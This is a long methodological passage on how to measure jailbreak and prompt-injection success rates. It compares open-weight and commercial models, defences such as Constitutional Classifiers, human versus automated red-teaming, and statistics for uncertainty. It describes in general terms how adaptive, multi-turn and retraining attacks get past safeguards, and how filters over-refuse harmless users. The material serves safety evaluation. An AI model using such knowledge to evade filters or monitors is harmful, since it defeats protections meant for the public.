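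Other settings matter mostly for open-weight models, because whoever runs the model has to choose them. One is the chat template, the format that marks where the system prompt, the user's message and the model's reply begin. Developers train refusals in that format, so using the wrong template may weaken them or leave the model unable to answer anything. Another is quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Its effect on a success rate is hard to predict, because the slight change to the model could weaken refusals or make harmful answers less useful.

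A hosting company makes all these choices for the tester and may add a filter or a default system prompt. The same attacks can therefore have different success rates on two hosts that offer nominally the same open-weight model. The tester should name the host as well as the model. If possible, she should also run a sample of the requests on a local copy at full precision, with the developer's template.

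### A service can change without notice

A commercial model's name doesn't tell a tester exactly which version or system prompt they are attacking. OpenAI warns that the scores it publishes for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its products, and the prompt for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, now mentions Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, so the company must have revised the prompt without changing the model's name.

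Filters can change too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 announced a temporarily wider safety margin against cyber jailbreaks while the company works on reducing false alarms. A cyber jailbreak success rate measured during that period could rise once Anthropic narrows the margin, even if the model and the attacks stay the same.

Anyone with the same downloaded weights can repeat a test years later. The original tester can record a checksum, a short code computed from the file, to identify the exact version. Chouldechova and colleagues were able to rerun a 2023 experiment on Llama 2 with more replies per request because the weights were still available. They couldn't have done this with a commercial model that its provider had since withdrawn.

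A commercial provider that learns of a jailbreak can train against it or block it for all its users, but a jailbreak for an open-weight model keeps working on every copy already downloaded. If a tester reuses published attacks, the success rate on commercial models may fall over time only because providers have read about those attacks and defended against them. Testing with new attacks would show whether a model has become more resistant in general.

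To detect changes in the targets during a test, the tester can send each one the same set of requests at the beginning, middle and end. If the attack success rate on this set changes by more than chance would explain, she shouldn't pool the results from before and after the change.

### When the model isn't able to help

Gemma's multi-turn rate of 25.86% may reflect its small size rather than the alignment that Chang and colleagues credit. The model may have complied in many conversations but produced nothing an attacker could use.

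Capability and safeguards affect the rate separately:

rate of useful harmful answers = share of attempts where the model complies × share of those answers that are useful

Suppose a small model complies with 60% of requests and 40% of those answers are useful, while a large model complies with 30% and 90% of those answers are useful. The small model then gives useful answers to 24% of requests, and the large model to 27%. A judge that counts only useful answers as successful attacks would rate the small model slightly safer, while one that counts any compliance would rate it twice as vulnerable.

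Cisco's definitions allow for this effect. In the open-weight study, a model failed a single-turn test if it produced harmful or inappropriate content, revealed sensitive information or bypassed its restrictions, which a weak model can easily do. A multi-turn attack succeeded only if it achieved the malicious goal. This could explain why Gemma had an above-average single-turn attack success rate but the lowest multi-turn rate. A model this small may also lose track of a request spread over five to ten turns.

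The results by type of attack are another reason to doubt the alignment explanation. Attacks that manipulate the context succeeded 33.7% of the time on Gemma and 35.8% on Mistral Large-2, the model with the highest overall rates, but only 5.1% on GPT-OSS-20b. If Google's safety training had made Gemma unusually resistant, one would expect its rate to be closer to GPT-OSS's than to Mistral's.

None of this proves that size was the cause. Chang and colleagues recommend testing models of different sizes from the same family. A more direct check would be to test a version of Gemma with its refusals trained away. If attacks on that version succeeded in only 30% of conversations, close to the published 25.86%, that would suggest Google's safety training did very little. A success rate of 90% would suggest the training accounts for most of Gemma's resistance.

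#### Does a lower rate mean better safeguards?

Greater capability can also lower a success rate, because a stronger model may recognise a disguised request more easily. *Safetywashing* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) examined how closely safety benchmarks track general capability. According to Conley and Chang, it found that scores on many of the benchmarks, including those for resistance to fixed attacks, rose with a model's capability and the computing power used to train it. Resistance to attacks that adapt correlated relatively weakly with capability. A developer could therefore present a better score on a fixed jailbreak test as progress in safety when the model had only become more capable.

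Conley and Chang use this result to argue against relying on single-turn benchmarks. But adaptive tests don't fully solve the problem, because Panfilov and colleagues found that a target more capable than the attacker model is much harder to jailbreak. This finding may be compatible with Ren and colleagues' correlation, which concerns only the target's capability and not the gap between target and attacker.

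To support the claim that private weights make a model safer, a tester should compare the attack success rates of open-weight and commercial models with similar scores on a general capability test. If commercial models resist attacks better overall but not in this comparison, openness probably didn't cause the gap. A buyer may not care about the cause, provided that the model resists attacks.

### What a prompting test leaves out

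In a jailbreak test, the attacker can only send messages. That is roughly true of real attacks on a commercial model, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also remove any filter that runs beside it, rewrite the system prompt, or retrain the model on examples of complying with harmful requests. An open-weight model that resists every jailbreak in a test may therefore offer little protection against someone willing to retrain it.

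Chang and colleagues report that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft described steps to make malicious retraining less likely, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not address safety or security in their technical reports. Cisco tested the models with prompts, not retraining, so its results can't show whether those steps work. The attack success rate for an open-weight model is best read as a measure of the risk to a company that deploys the model unchanged and lets the public use it.

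For a monitored commercial service, a prompting test can instead overstate how often attacks would succeed. OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* describes three layers of protection: the model's own refusals, classifiers that check the traffic, and later detection and disruption of misuse. A tester who has permission to attack the service, or who spreads requests over many accounts, may never encounter the third layer.

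Suspensions reduce the value of retries in particular. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each failed attempt has a 10% chance of getting the account suspended. The chance of succeeding before suspension is:

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10) = 9.2%

Without suspensions, the attacker would have a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 tries. With suspensions, her chance is 9.2% with one account and about 38% with five, so the protection depends heavily on how hard it is to open new accounts. A published best-of-100 rate overstates her chances unless she can easily get around the suspensions.

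### The developers' own tables

The results that developers publish with their models don't avoid these problems, because the tests in the newest documents differ from one another as much as Cisco's two studies do.

| Test | One trial | What counts as safe | Production filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, single requests | One harmful request in one of seven languages | The reply does not facilitate the harm | Off |
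| Claude Opus 5, conversations | One conversation with a simulated user | Appropriate behaviour throughout, under a rubric for that risk | Off |
| Claude Opus 5, cyber attacks | One task with up to 400 calls to the model | An automated check finds that the attacker missed the goal | On |
| GPT-6 Astra, static | One prompt written by an attacker model | The model refuses unsafe assistance | Off |
| GPT-6 Astra, multi-turn | A budget of n adaptive attacks | No unsafe assistance in any of the n attacks | Off |

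Anthropic describes the prompts in the first row as harmful requests, not as attempts to get around the model's training, so the row isn't strictly a jailbreak test. Its 3.66% failure rate on the API isn't comparable with OpenAI's results on prompts designed to break models. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every request that wasn't refused counts as a successful attack, the attack success rates are 8.5% and 41%. Astra's rate is more than twice Anthropic's figure, but Astra may have faced much harder prompts.

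The comparison between OpenAI's own models has a different weakness, which OpenAI acknowledges. The company's attacker models wrote the static prompts to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so the earlier models were bound to do badly. Half the prompts came from an attacker that had not contributed to Astra's training data, which helps to show that Astra hadn't merely learned to recognise one attacker's style. But those prompts also targeted Astra's predecessors, so Astra still had an advantage.

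The multi-turn test is more informative because it uses only attackers held out from training and reports results for different budgets. Its score is the percentage of requests on which the model stays safe across all n attacks, so the best-of-n attack success rate is 100% minus that score. A model that scores 80% over ten attacks has a best-of-10 rate of 20%. Anthropic's multi-turn score covers one conversation per test case, with Claude Opus 4.6 writing the user's turns. The company warns against comparing its scores even between risk areas, because each area has a different rubric.

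The summaries can leave out the figures altogether. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol without giving a rate. In its summary for Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports that the model had a slightly lower harmless-response rate than Opus 5 on single requests, and that multi-turn results improved for biological weapons but got worse for surveillance and influence operations. An average over those topics could have shown no change.

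Open-weight developers often publish even less data to compare. OpenAI did publish jailbreak results for GPT-OSS-20b in 2025, with refusal rates between 96.0% and 98.2%. Chang and colleagues call their own results roughly consistent with these, which is fair for their single-turn attack success rate of 6.35%. But their multi-turn rate of 39.66% is about ten times the 4.0% implied by OpenAI's lowest refusal rate, and a buyer who relied on the model card would have had no warning of this multi-turn rate.

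Anthropic itself has since criticised this kind of reporting. It argued in a November 2026 paper that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real use, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's models. According to Chronist's *Key Findings from Anthropic × OpenAI Joint Safety Evaluation*, they wanted to observe the models' tendencies rather than make a strict head-to-head comparison.

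### A matched test

Gray Swan, an AI security company, already uses the same procedure to test both kinds of model for vulnerability to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that open models were generally more vulnerable. Across 15 attacks, the chance of a compromise was 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 2.3% for Google's commercial Gemini 4 Argon. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

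This is better evidence of a difference between the groups than Cisco's two averages, because the measure is the same for every model. But the attacker is a third party, not the user, so the result may not carry over to jailbreaks. The result also doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the safeguards around them.

A matched jailbreak test would use the same requests, attacker, budget and judge on every target during the same weeks, and would run each model both bare and with safeguards. The results might look like this:

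| | Bare model | With system prompt and filter |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial model | 30% | 6% |
| Open-weight model | 45% | 12% |

The gap in attack success rate between the bare open-weight model and the finished commercial product is 39 points. Of these, 15 points are the gap between the bare models, and 24 come from the commercial model's safeguards. With safeguards on both models, the gap is 6 points, which is the relevant figure for a company choosing between two finished systems.

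When adding safeguards to the open-weight model, the tester can use the same system prompt and filter for both models or the best safeguards available for each. The first option makes it easier to compare the models themselves. The second compares the products more realistically, but a better filter may hide the fact that one model is more easily jailbroken.

The bare commercial rate is usually the hardest to get, because an outside tester can't be sure the provider has switched everything off. OpenAI and Anthropic can run such tests themselves, as their system cards show, and they could give outsiders the same access. If they don't, the tester should leave that table cell empty instead of filling it with an API result.

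The tester should include several commercial and several open-weight models of similar capability, list every reasoning mode separately, and avoid letting one company dominate an average. She should alternate between targets throughout the test so that a service update or a change in the attacker model doesn't affect only one group. People should also check a sample of the judge's verdicts for every target.

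Open-weight models also need to be tested after being retrained to comply with harmful requests, with that rate reported separately and left out of the averages. Suppose retraining raises the open-weight model's rate from 45% to 95%. The 12% in the table would still be useful to a company that runs the model behind a filter and controls who can change it. An attacker with his own copy could retrain it, so the 95% is the relevant rate for him.

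## Testing a safety mechanism rather than a model

A company that has chosen a model may still have to decide whether to pay for a filter or extra safety training. To find out what it would gain, it needs to test the model with and without the mechanism, using the same requests, attacker, judge and budget.

### The with-and-without comparison

Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, call the result the defence gain:

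defence gain = ASR without the mechanism − ASR with it

A filter that lowers the rate from 40% to 10% has a gain of 30 percentage points, or a relative reduction of 75%. The gain can't be larger than the rate without the mechanism, so a test that uses a weak attack is uninformative. For example, *AutoDojo* (2026) tests defences against prompt injection, and its fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence. With that attack, even a defence that did nothing would appear to keep the rate near zero.

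The gain is also a net figure. A mechanism stops some attacks that would otherwise succeed, but it may also cause others to succeed that would otherwise fail, which Hong and colleagues call backfire. They found that RPO, a defence that adds an optimised safety instruction to the prompt, had an average gain of −3.2 points and a backfire rate of 17.7% on five open-weight models. These figures imply that RPO stopped about 14.5% of the attacks (17.7 − 3.2). A reader who saw only the gain would think that RPO had changed very little.

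Some changes in both directions may be random. To find out how many, the tester can run the model twice without the mechanism and count how often the verdict changes.

The choice of judge can determine whether a mechanism seems to help. RPO's gain was −3.2 points with a GPT judge, +0.8 with HarmBench's classifier and +2.0 with a search for refusal phrases. A mechanism can also change the judge's error rates by changing how replies are worded, so evaluators should check the judge's verdicts both with and without the mechanism.

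### What a single-turn test can assess

Refusal training changes the model's weights, so the comparison requires a second version of the model without that training. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) had one for *Constitutional Classifiers* because they work at Anthropic. On a sample of attack prompts, the version without safety training had an ASR of about 16%, and the version with it about 14%. Outside testers can usually make this comparison only with open-weight models. They should also give both versions ordinary tasks to check whether the training made the model less capable. A single-turn test can measure the effect of refusal training only on the first reply, not on whether the model would still refuse later in a conversation.

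A message filter checks each message or reply without the conversation history, so a single-turn test can measure how it treats any particular message. The difficulty is choosing the messages, since a filter that blocks every direct request may still let through the film attacker's questions. A tester can save the messages from multi-turn attacks and run them through the filter one at a time.

A conversation monitor looks for patterns across turns. A single-turn test contains no earlier turns for it to check, so the test measures only how well it filters individual messages. Hong and colleagues tested nine defences using only single-turn attacks, and describe screening each turn separately as insufficient against attacks that exploit the accumulated conversation.

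*SpecGuard* (2026) compared several defences on two sets of multi-turn dialogues. Two guardrail classifiers caught between 54% and 68% of the harmful dialogues and wrongly flagged between 12% and 24% of the harmless ones. Two defences that alter the model's weights caught 80% to 83% and wrongly flagged 7% to 9%. These detection rates can't be converted directly into ASRs, because the model might still refuse in a dialogue that the detector misses.

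The time of detection matters too. A monitor that flags an attack after the harmful reply has reached the attacker may get full credit for detection without preventing anything. *SpecGuard* therefore records how far into each dialogue its monitor first had enough evidence.

Testers can also switch off one part of a mechanism. In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, researchers at the security company Zscaler tested a monitor on 14,038 conversations. Its false-positive rate was 2.26 points lower when it used two ways of relating turns to each other than when it used only one of them.

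### Scale AI's human testers

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested four defences applied to Llama 3 8B. It used 240 HarmBench requests and compared experienced human testers with six automated single-turn attacks.

| Defence | Best automated attack | Any of the six automated attacks | Human testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
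| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET | 0% (from its developers' paper) | 0% (same source) | 70.4% |

The study's main claim is that human attackers achieved success rates above 70% against defences that kept automated attacks to single-digit rates. In the table, this is clearly true only of LAT. The human rate for RR was below 70%, and DERTA also did badly against automated attacks. CYGNET's 0% comes from a different test, possibly with a different system prompt, and Li and colleagues warn against comparing it directly with their own 70.4%.

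Several things changed together between the automated and human tests:

- **Skill:** most of the testers had already attacked at least three leading language models before their release.
- **Turns:** the testers could send as many messages as they liked, and 91.6% of their successful HarmBench conversations took more than one turn.
- **Attempts:** up to three people tried each request, with 30 minutes each and no limit on queries. They could also choose between three temperatures.

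Two other differences favoured the automated attacks, so they can't explain why people did better. Some of the automated attacks could use the model's weights, and their successes needed approval from only one human reviewer, while the human testers' successes needed approval from two.

We can't conclude from the 91.6% that the extra turns were responsible. If we count only the conversations that succeeded in one turn, and assume their share was the same for every defence, we calculate that the human success rate against LAT falls to about 6%, close to that of the best automated attack. But testers who knew they had only one message would have written it differently. The single-message versions by Ha and colleagues often worked as well, so the testers' skill with wording probably explains part of the gap. The four-arm design could have separated the effect of turns from the effect of attempts.

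The results also don't include a human success rate for Llama 3 8B with no added defence. If the same people would have succeeded on 95% of requests without RR, then RR lowered their success rate by about 43 points. If they would have succeeded on 55%, RR made little difference. The study shows that a low automated rate does not guarantee a low human rate, but it can't show how much any defence helped against people.

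The published collection of 537 conversations and 2,912 prompts contains only successful attacks, so nobody can calculate an ASR from it. Other researchers can replay it against a new defence, but they would be using a fixed set of attacks that worked on older defences.

### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack uses messages the attacker prepared without seeing how the mechanism responds. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that adaptive attacks, which are adjusted to the defence, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of 12 published defences. The original evaluations had reported rates near zero for most of the 12.

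In Cisco's open-weight report, Chang and colleagues misdescribe this result as a contrast between static single-turn attacks and adaptive multi-turn ones, and say that it matches their own findings. Nasr and colleagues actually compare adaptive attacks with fixed prompts and with weak automated searches that were not designed for the defence being tested. Adaptive attacks can be single-turn, as PAIR is. A company that relied on Cisco's description might add turns to its test but still send the same script to every defence.

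Two prompt-injection studies from 2026 suggest a smaller gap between static and adaptive attacks. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, the average ASR on a small Qwen model rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On a Llama model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. The rates are for the attack that worked best on each defence, so the gap may depend partly on how many attacks of each kind the researchers tried.

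In *AutoDojo*, adapting the attack raised the ASR against a filter called PIGuard from 0% to 28.0% on GPT-4o-mini, but only to 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a few cases, mostly against weak defences, the adaptive attack did worse than the static one, so testers should run both.

A saved set of prompts can also bias the comparison. Prompts selected because they work on the unprotected model start with a high success rate, and few of them will have been designed to get past the mechanism. Prompts written to get past the mechanism may do poorly on the unprotected model, which leaves less room for the mechanism to lower the rate. It is better to rerun the whole attack on each version, with the same budget but new messages. Hong and colleagues did this with search-based attacks, which had access to the defended system's replies as they ran.

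### What harmless users pay

A test of a safety mechanism must measure its drawbacks as well as its benefits, and the most obvious drawback is refusing harmless requests. A filter's false alarms add up over a conversation, as a judge's do. If a filter wrongly flags a share f of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of n harmless messages is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

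| False alarms per message | 10 messages | 50 messages | 100 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 22.2% | 39.4% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |

If errors were independent, a filter that correctly allows 99% of harmless messages would interrupt well over a third of harmless 50-message conversations. In practice, errors cluster, so a chemistry teacher may trigger the filter repeatedly while most people never do. Clustering lowers the share of conversations affected but concentrates the interruptions on people with a legitimate interest in a sensitive subject.

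A monitor that gives one verdict per conversation avoids this accumulation, but its false alarm rate still depends on its threshold. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested detectors on about 1,000 harmless conversations with 2 to 16 user messages. The researchers set each detector's threshold to catch 90% of the harmful conversations in a separate benchmark. One detector flagged 11.6% of the harmless conversations when its threshold was set on the first version of that benchmark and 20.0% when it was set on a reworded version. Two others flagged none. A developer should therefore measure false alarms on its own traffic after setting the threshold.

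Defences have drawbacks besides refusals. Hong and colleagues also gave six models multiple-choice questions, and without an added defence the models answered with 89.2% accuracy.

| Defence | ASR without | ASR with | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in harmless refusals (points) | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | 26.5% | 2.7% | −60.6 | +68.0 | 9.1 |
| Back-translation | 26.5% | 4.6% | −78.5 | +5.3 | 15.1 |
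| Input filter | 26.6% | 9.9% | −69.0 | +15.0 | 5.6 |
| JailGuard | 26.6% | 16.5% | −18.2 | +20.0 | 79.9 |
| SmoothLLM | 26.5% | 22.8% | −2.8 | 0.0 | 104.4 |

Back-translation, which reconstructs the user's prompt, caused few extra refusals but ruined most of the answers. A tester who counted only refusals would have missed this damage. SmoothLLM did little damage to the answers, but it was by far the slowest and stopped few attacks.

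The two filters in the table are crude and rely on lists of words and phrases, so these results don't show that all filters reduce usefulness this much. A defence called PRIME Guard, which handles prompts according to their apparent risk, lowered the ASR on five open-weight models from 37.9% to 6.9%, but it also lowered multiple-choice accuracy by four points. The loss was larger on open-ended tasks, where the share of users' constraints that the models met fell by about 12 points on one benchmark.

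A safety mechanism can also reduce a model's usefulness by more than the tested attack seems to justify. In *AutoDojo*, the DRIFT defence reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's score on useful work from 70.2% to 45.6%, although the static attack had succeeded only 0.3% of the time against the model without any defence.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters trained on examples that a language model wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden topics. One classifier checks the user's input, and another checks the reply as the model produces it. The 2025 paper is best known for three results, which come from two different systems. Testers spent thousands of hours on the first system without finding a universal jailbreak. The second reduced the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4% and increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points.

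| System | Result under attack | Cost in refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics | No universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours | About 44% of traffic refused |
| Improved version for the same topics | Lower ASR than the prototype on a sample of the testers' prompts | About 1.74% false positives |
| Improved version for chemical weapons only | ASR fell from 86% to 4.4% | 0.38 points more refusals |

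The prototype that people attacked for thousands of hours was therefore much too strict for ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this and note that no red teamers had specifically targeted the improved version on the same topics.

Jailbreak prompts succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The test used 5,681 prompts built with techniques not found in the classifiers' augmented training data. Anthropic had first removed prompts that failed even on a model without safety training, which helps to explain the high rate without classifiers.

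On a sample of prompts that the human testers had written for the guarded system, the success rate without classifiers was only about 14%, even though the model had no safety training. An input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and both classifiers together reduced it to 0.5%. The two classifiers lowered the success rate by 81.6 percentage points in the first comparison and 13.5 in the second, but the relative reductions were almost the same, at 95% and 96% (all calculated from the reported rates).

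The extra refusals work out to about 19 in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. The classifiers also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

#### Judging replies in context

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the separate input and output checks with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the conversation that led to it. The classifier could therefore catch the film chatbot's last reply, which looks harmless by itself.

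A classifier that read everything in context used 50% more compute than the previous generation of classifiers. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues added a less demanding first check and sent only suspicious exchanges on to that classifier. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. It sent about 5.5% of traffic on for the second check.

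The table gives the results of human testing. A high-risk break is an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| System | Model guarded | High-risk breaks | Queries | Traffic refused | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
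| Two-stage version | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final version had one break in 198,000 queries. At the previous generation's rate, the expected number would be between three and four, so the result is encouraging but rests on very few events. The guarded model also changed between tests, as did the target questions and bounty terms for the two-stage version, so this isn't a strict with-and-without comparison. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the change of model matters little because the classifiers provide most of the protection.

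The reduction in compute is clearer than the reduction in refusals. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, a summary of the paper, reports that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the paper's table lists 0.073% for the previous generation. From that figure, the fall to 0.05% is about a third. Both intermediate versions also refused less than the final one.

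The units may also differ. The 0.38% came from a sample of conversations, while the 0.05% is a share of queries. If errors were independent, a rate of 0.05% per query would give a conversation of eight queries about a 0.4% chance of at least one error. The 0.05% also includes any harmful queries that were flagged, so the rate for harmless queries could be lower.

### Hours and queries until a general break

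For a mechanism this strong, the ASR can become too small to be informative. One break in 198,000 queries is a rate of about 0.0005%, but the person who found it had a reusable method that worked on most of the target questions. Unlike an ASR, which describes how often a given kind of attempt succeeds, effort measures capture how much work it takes to find such a method.

Developers need both attack success rates on recorded exchanges and tests by people who can adapt to the system. Cunningham and colleagues used attack success rates on about 7,000 recorded exchanges to choose between probe designs, since repeating months of human testing for every design would have been impractical. They then used human testing to judge the finished system.

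Different ways of counting effort can give very different results. The person who broke the final version took 30 hours, but all the testers together spent about 1,736 hours. An organiser hiring similar people should expect to pay for something closer to 1,736 hours per break, though this is a rough estimate from a single success.

The average time of successful attacks can mislead because it leaves out everyone who failed. In the Scale AI study, successful attacks took an average of 13.9 minutes on RR and 17.3 on LAT, although people succeeded much less often on RR. The 30-minute limit also excluded any attack that would have taken longer.

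If nobody finds a general jailbreak, the testers' total effort is only a lower limit on the effort needed to find one. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs and the testers' own reports, which may have overstated the time, that their testers spent 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). The testers also had help that a real attacker might lack, including a description of the system and feedback on which answers had scored well enough.

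How much an hour of effort achieves also depends on who is working. In the bounty programme for the two-stage version, nobody found a method that answered all eight questions in enough detail, but experts outside the programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools. Counting queries instead of hours doesn't solve this problem, because a program can send thousands of queries in the time a person needs to think of one good one. FAR.AI's price in dollars combines hours and queries, but it changes with wages and computing costs.

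Even the number of general breaks depends on the system and the standard. The 2025 paper reports none against the prototype, Anthropic's later summary mentions one against the first generation, and Cunningham and colleagues count four against their implementation of it, using a standard of half the detail an unguarded model gives. An effort figure should therefore come with the version tested, the standard for a break, the testers' experience and pay, and the help they received. It also covers only the effort of finding a break for the first time. If someone publishes the method, the next attacker needs very little effort until the provider blocks it.

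## Calculating uncertainty and reporting the result

Cisco published a multi-turn attack success rate of 24.68% for GPT-5.4, based on about 466 attacks (6,986 ÷ 15, because the report gives only the total). Another 466 attacks of the same kind would have produced a slightly different rate. A confidence interval shows how far apart the rates from such repeats are likely to be.

### The binomial interval

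If a test has n independent trials and a share p of them succeed, the usual 95% interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Conley and Chang use this formula for all 15 models. For a success rate of 24.68% in 466 attacks, it gives a margin of ±3.9 percentage points, or an interval from 20.8% to 28.6%. If they repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate, provided the trials were independent and the judge made no mistakes. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many trials.

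The formula is unreliable when there are few trials. For one success in five, it gives −15% to 55%. The Wilson interval, which most statistics software can calculate, gives 4% to 62% for the same result. Most cells in Cisco's grid of models and content categories are based on five attacks each, and Conley and Chang advise readers to treat the results in such cells as hypotheses to test with more attacks.

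### When several attacks share a request

The formula also fails when the trials aren't independent, and here a large sample is no protection. If a model never gives up a certain piece of information, five attempts to get it will all fail, and the last four tell the tester very little. The design effect measures how much this inflates the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of attacks per request and ρ is the correlation between the results of two attacks on the same request. A ρ of 0 means one result doesn't help predict another, and a ρ of 1 means attacks on the same request always succeed or fail together. The interval widens by a factor of the square root of the design effect.

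With 4.8 attacks per request and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 3.8 × 0.3 = 2.14, and GPT-5.4's interval grows from ±3.9 to ±5.7 points. Both inputs are illustrative. Cisco's 4.8 is an average per conversation, not per request, and its report gives no correlation. Other values of ρ would give these results (arithmetic):

| Correlation | Design effect | Equivalent independent attacks | Interval |
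|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 466 | ±3.9 points |
| 0.1 | 1.38 | 338 | ±4.6 points |
| 0.3 | 2.14 | 218 | ±5.7 points |
| 0.6 | 3.28 | 142 | ±7.1 points |
| 1 | 4.80 | 97 | ±8.6 points |

A tester with money for more trials should therefore usually spend it on more requests rather than on more attempts per request. With 97 requests and a correlation of 0.3, even unlimited attempts per request couldn't narrow the interval below ±4.7 points. Doubling the number of requests while keeping 4.8 attempts per request would narrow it to about ±4.1.

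Attacks can share a session as well as a request. In Uchibeke's payment contest, the 103 attempts with the forged notice came from only eight sessions, so they count as much closer to eight independent attempts than to 103 for estimating how often such tricks work.

### Resampling by request

A tester who has kept the result of every attempt can calculate the interval with a cluster bootstrap, without guessing the correlation. A program draws requests at random from the test's list, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the list contains. It keeps every attempt on each request it draws and recalculates the rate. After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the recalculated rates form the interval. The method also works for best-of-K rates and for gaps between models.

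The earlier example with four requests and five attempts each shows how much the choice of method matters. Request A succeeded five times, B and C once each and D never, for a per-attempt rate of 35%. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between an estimate and the truth, is 11 points if we treat the 20 attempts as independent. It is 19 points if we resample by request. (Four requests are far too few for a real bootstrap, which needs at least several dozen.)

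A developer who reruns a fixed list of requests to see whether an update changed the model needs a smaller figure. If the observed shares were the true chances of success and the tester ran the same four requests again, the rate would typically move by only about 6 points, because A would always succeed and D would always fail. The 19-point figure is still needed for generalising to harmful requests outside the list.

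### Comparing two protocols on the same requests

When two protocols use the same requests, the tester can compare their results request by request. For example, a tester might try each of 200 requests once with a single message and once in a conversation of up to five turns.

| | Conversation succeeds | Conversation fails |
|---|---|---|
| Single message succeeds | 30 | 10 |
| Single message fails | 34 | 126 |

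The single-turn success rate is 20% and the multi-turn rate is 32%. Both protocols had the same result on 156 requests, so the difference comes entirely from the other 44, of which 34 succeeded only in the multi-turn test and 10 only in the single-turn test. If the protocols were equally effective, those 44 should split about evenly. By McNemar's test, chance would then produce a split at least as uneven as 34 to 10 about once in 2,600 tries.

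Pairing also narrows the interval for the difference, which is 12 ± 6.3 points here but would be 12 ± 8.5 with two separate sets of 200 requests. With several attempts per request, the tester can calculate the difference in success rate for each request and then resample the requests to get the interval.

A tiny p-value doesn't reveal why the conversations did better, which takes something like the four-arm design.

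### Uncertainty in rankings

Six of the 15 models Cisco tested have multi-turn rates between 11.16% (Claude Opus 4.5) and 13.53% (Claude Haiku 4.5). The difference between those two is 2.4 points, with a margin of error of ±4.2 points even if every attack was independent. Another run could easily change how these six models rank.

Checking whether two intervals overlap isn't a reliable way to tell whether two success rates differ. GPT-5.4 Nano's interval (9.6% to 15.6%) overlaps Nova 2 Lite's (5.4% to 10.3%), but the interval for the difference, 4.7 ± 3.9 points, excludes zero. With the illustrative design effect of 2.14, the margin grows to ±5.7 points and the interval includes zero. If both models faced the same requests, a paired analysis could narrow the interval. The tester should therefore calculate an interval for each difference that matters, using a method that accounts for the actual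 test design.

Comparing every pair of 15 models takes 105 tests. If all 15 were equally safe, tests with a 5% false positive rate would still produce about five "significant" differences. For a whole ranking, it is better to resample the requests many times, using the same draw for every model, and rank the models again each time. The report can then give a range with each rank, such as "third, plausibly second to eighth".

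### When no attack succeeds

If none of the 466 attacks on a model had worked, the binomial formula would give an interval of 0% ± 0, which wrongly implies that the true rate is certain to be zero. A better upper limit is the highest true rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no successes. If the true rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of about 3 ÷ n, which is about 0.6% for 466 attacks. With the clustering assumed above, the limit is about 1.4%.

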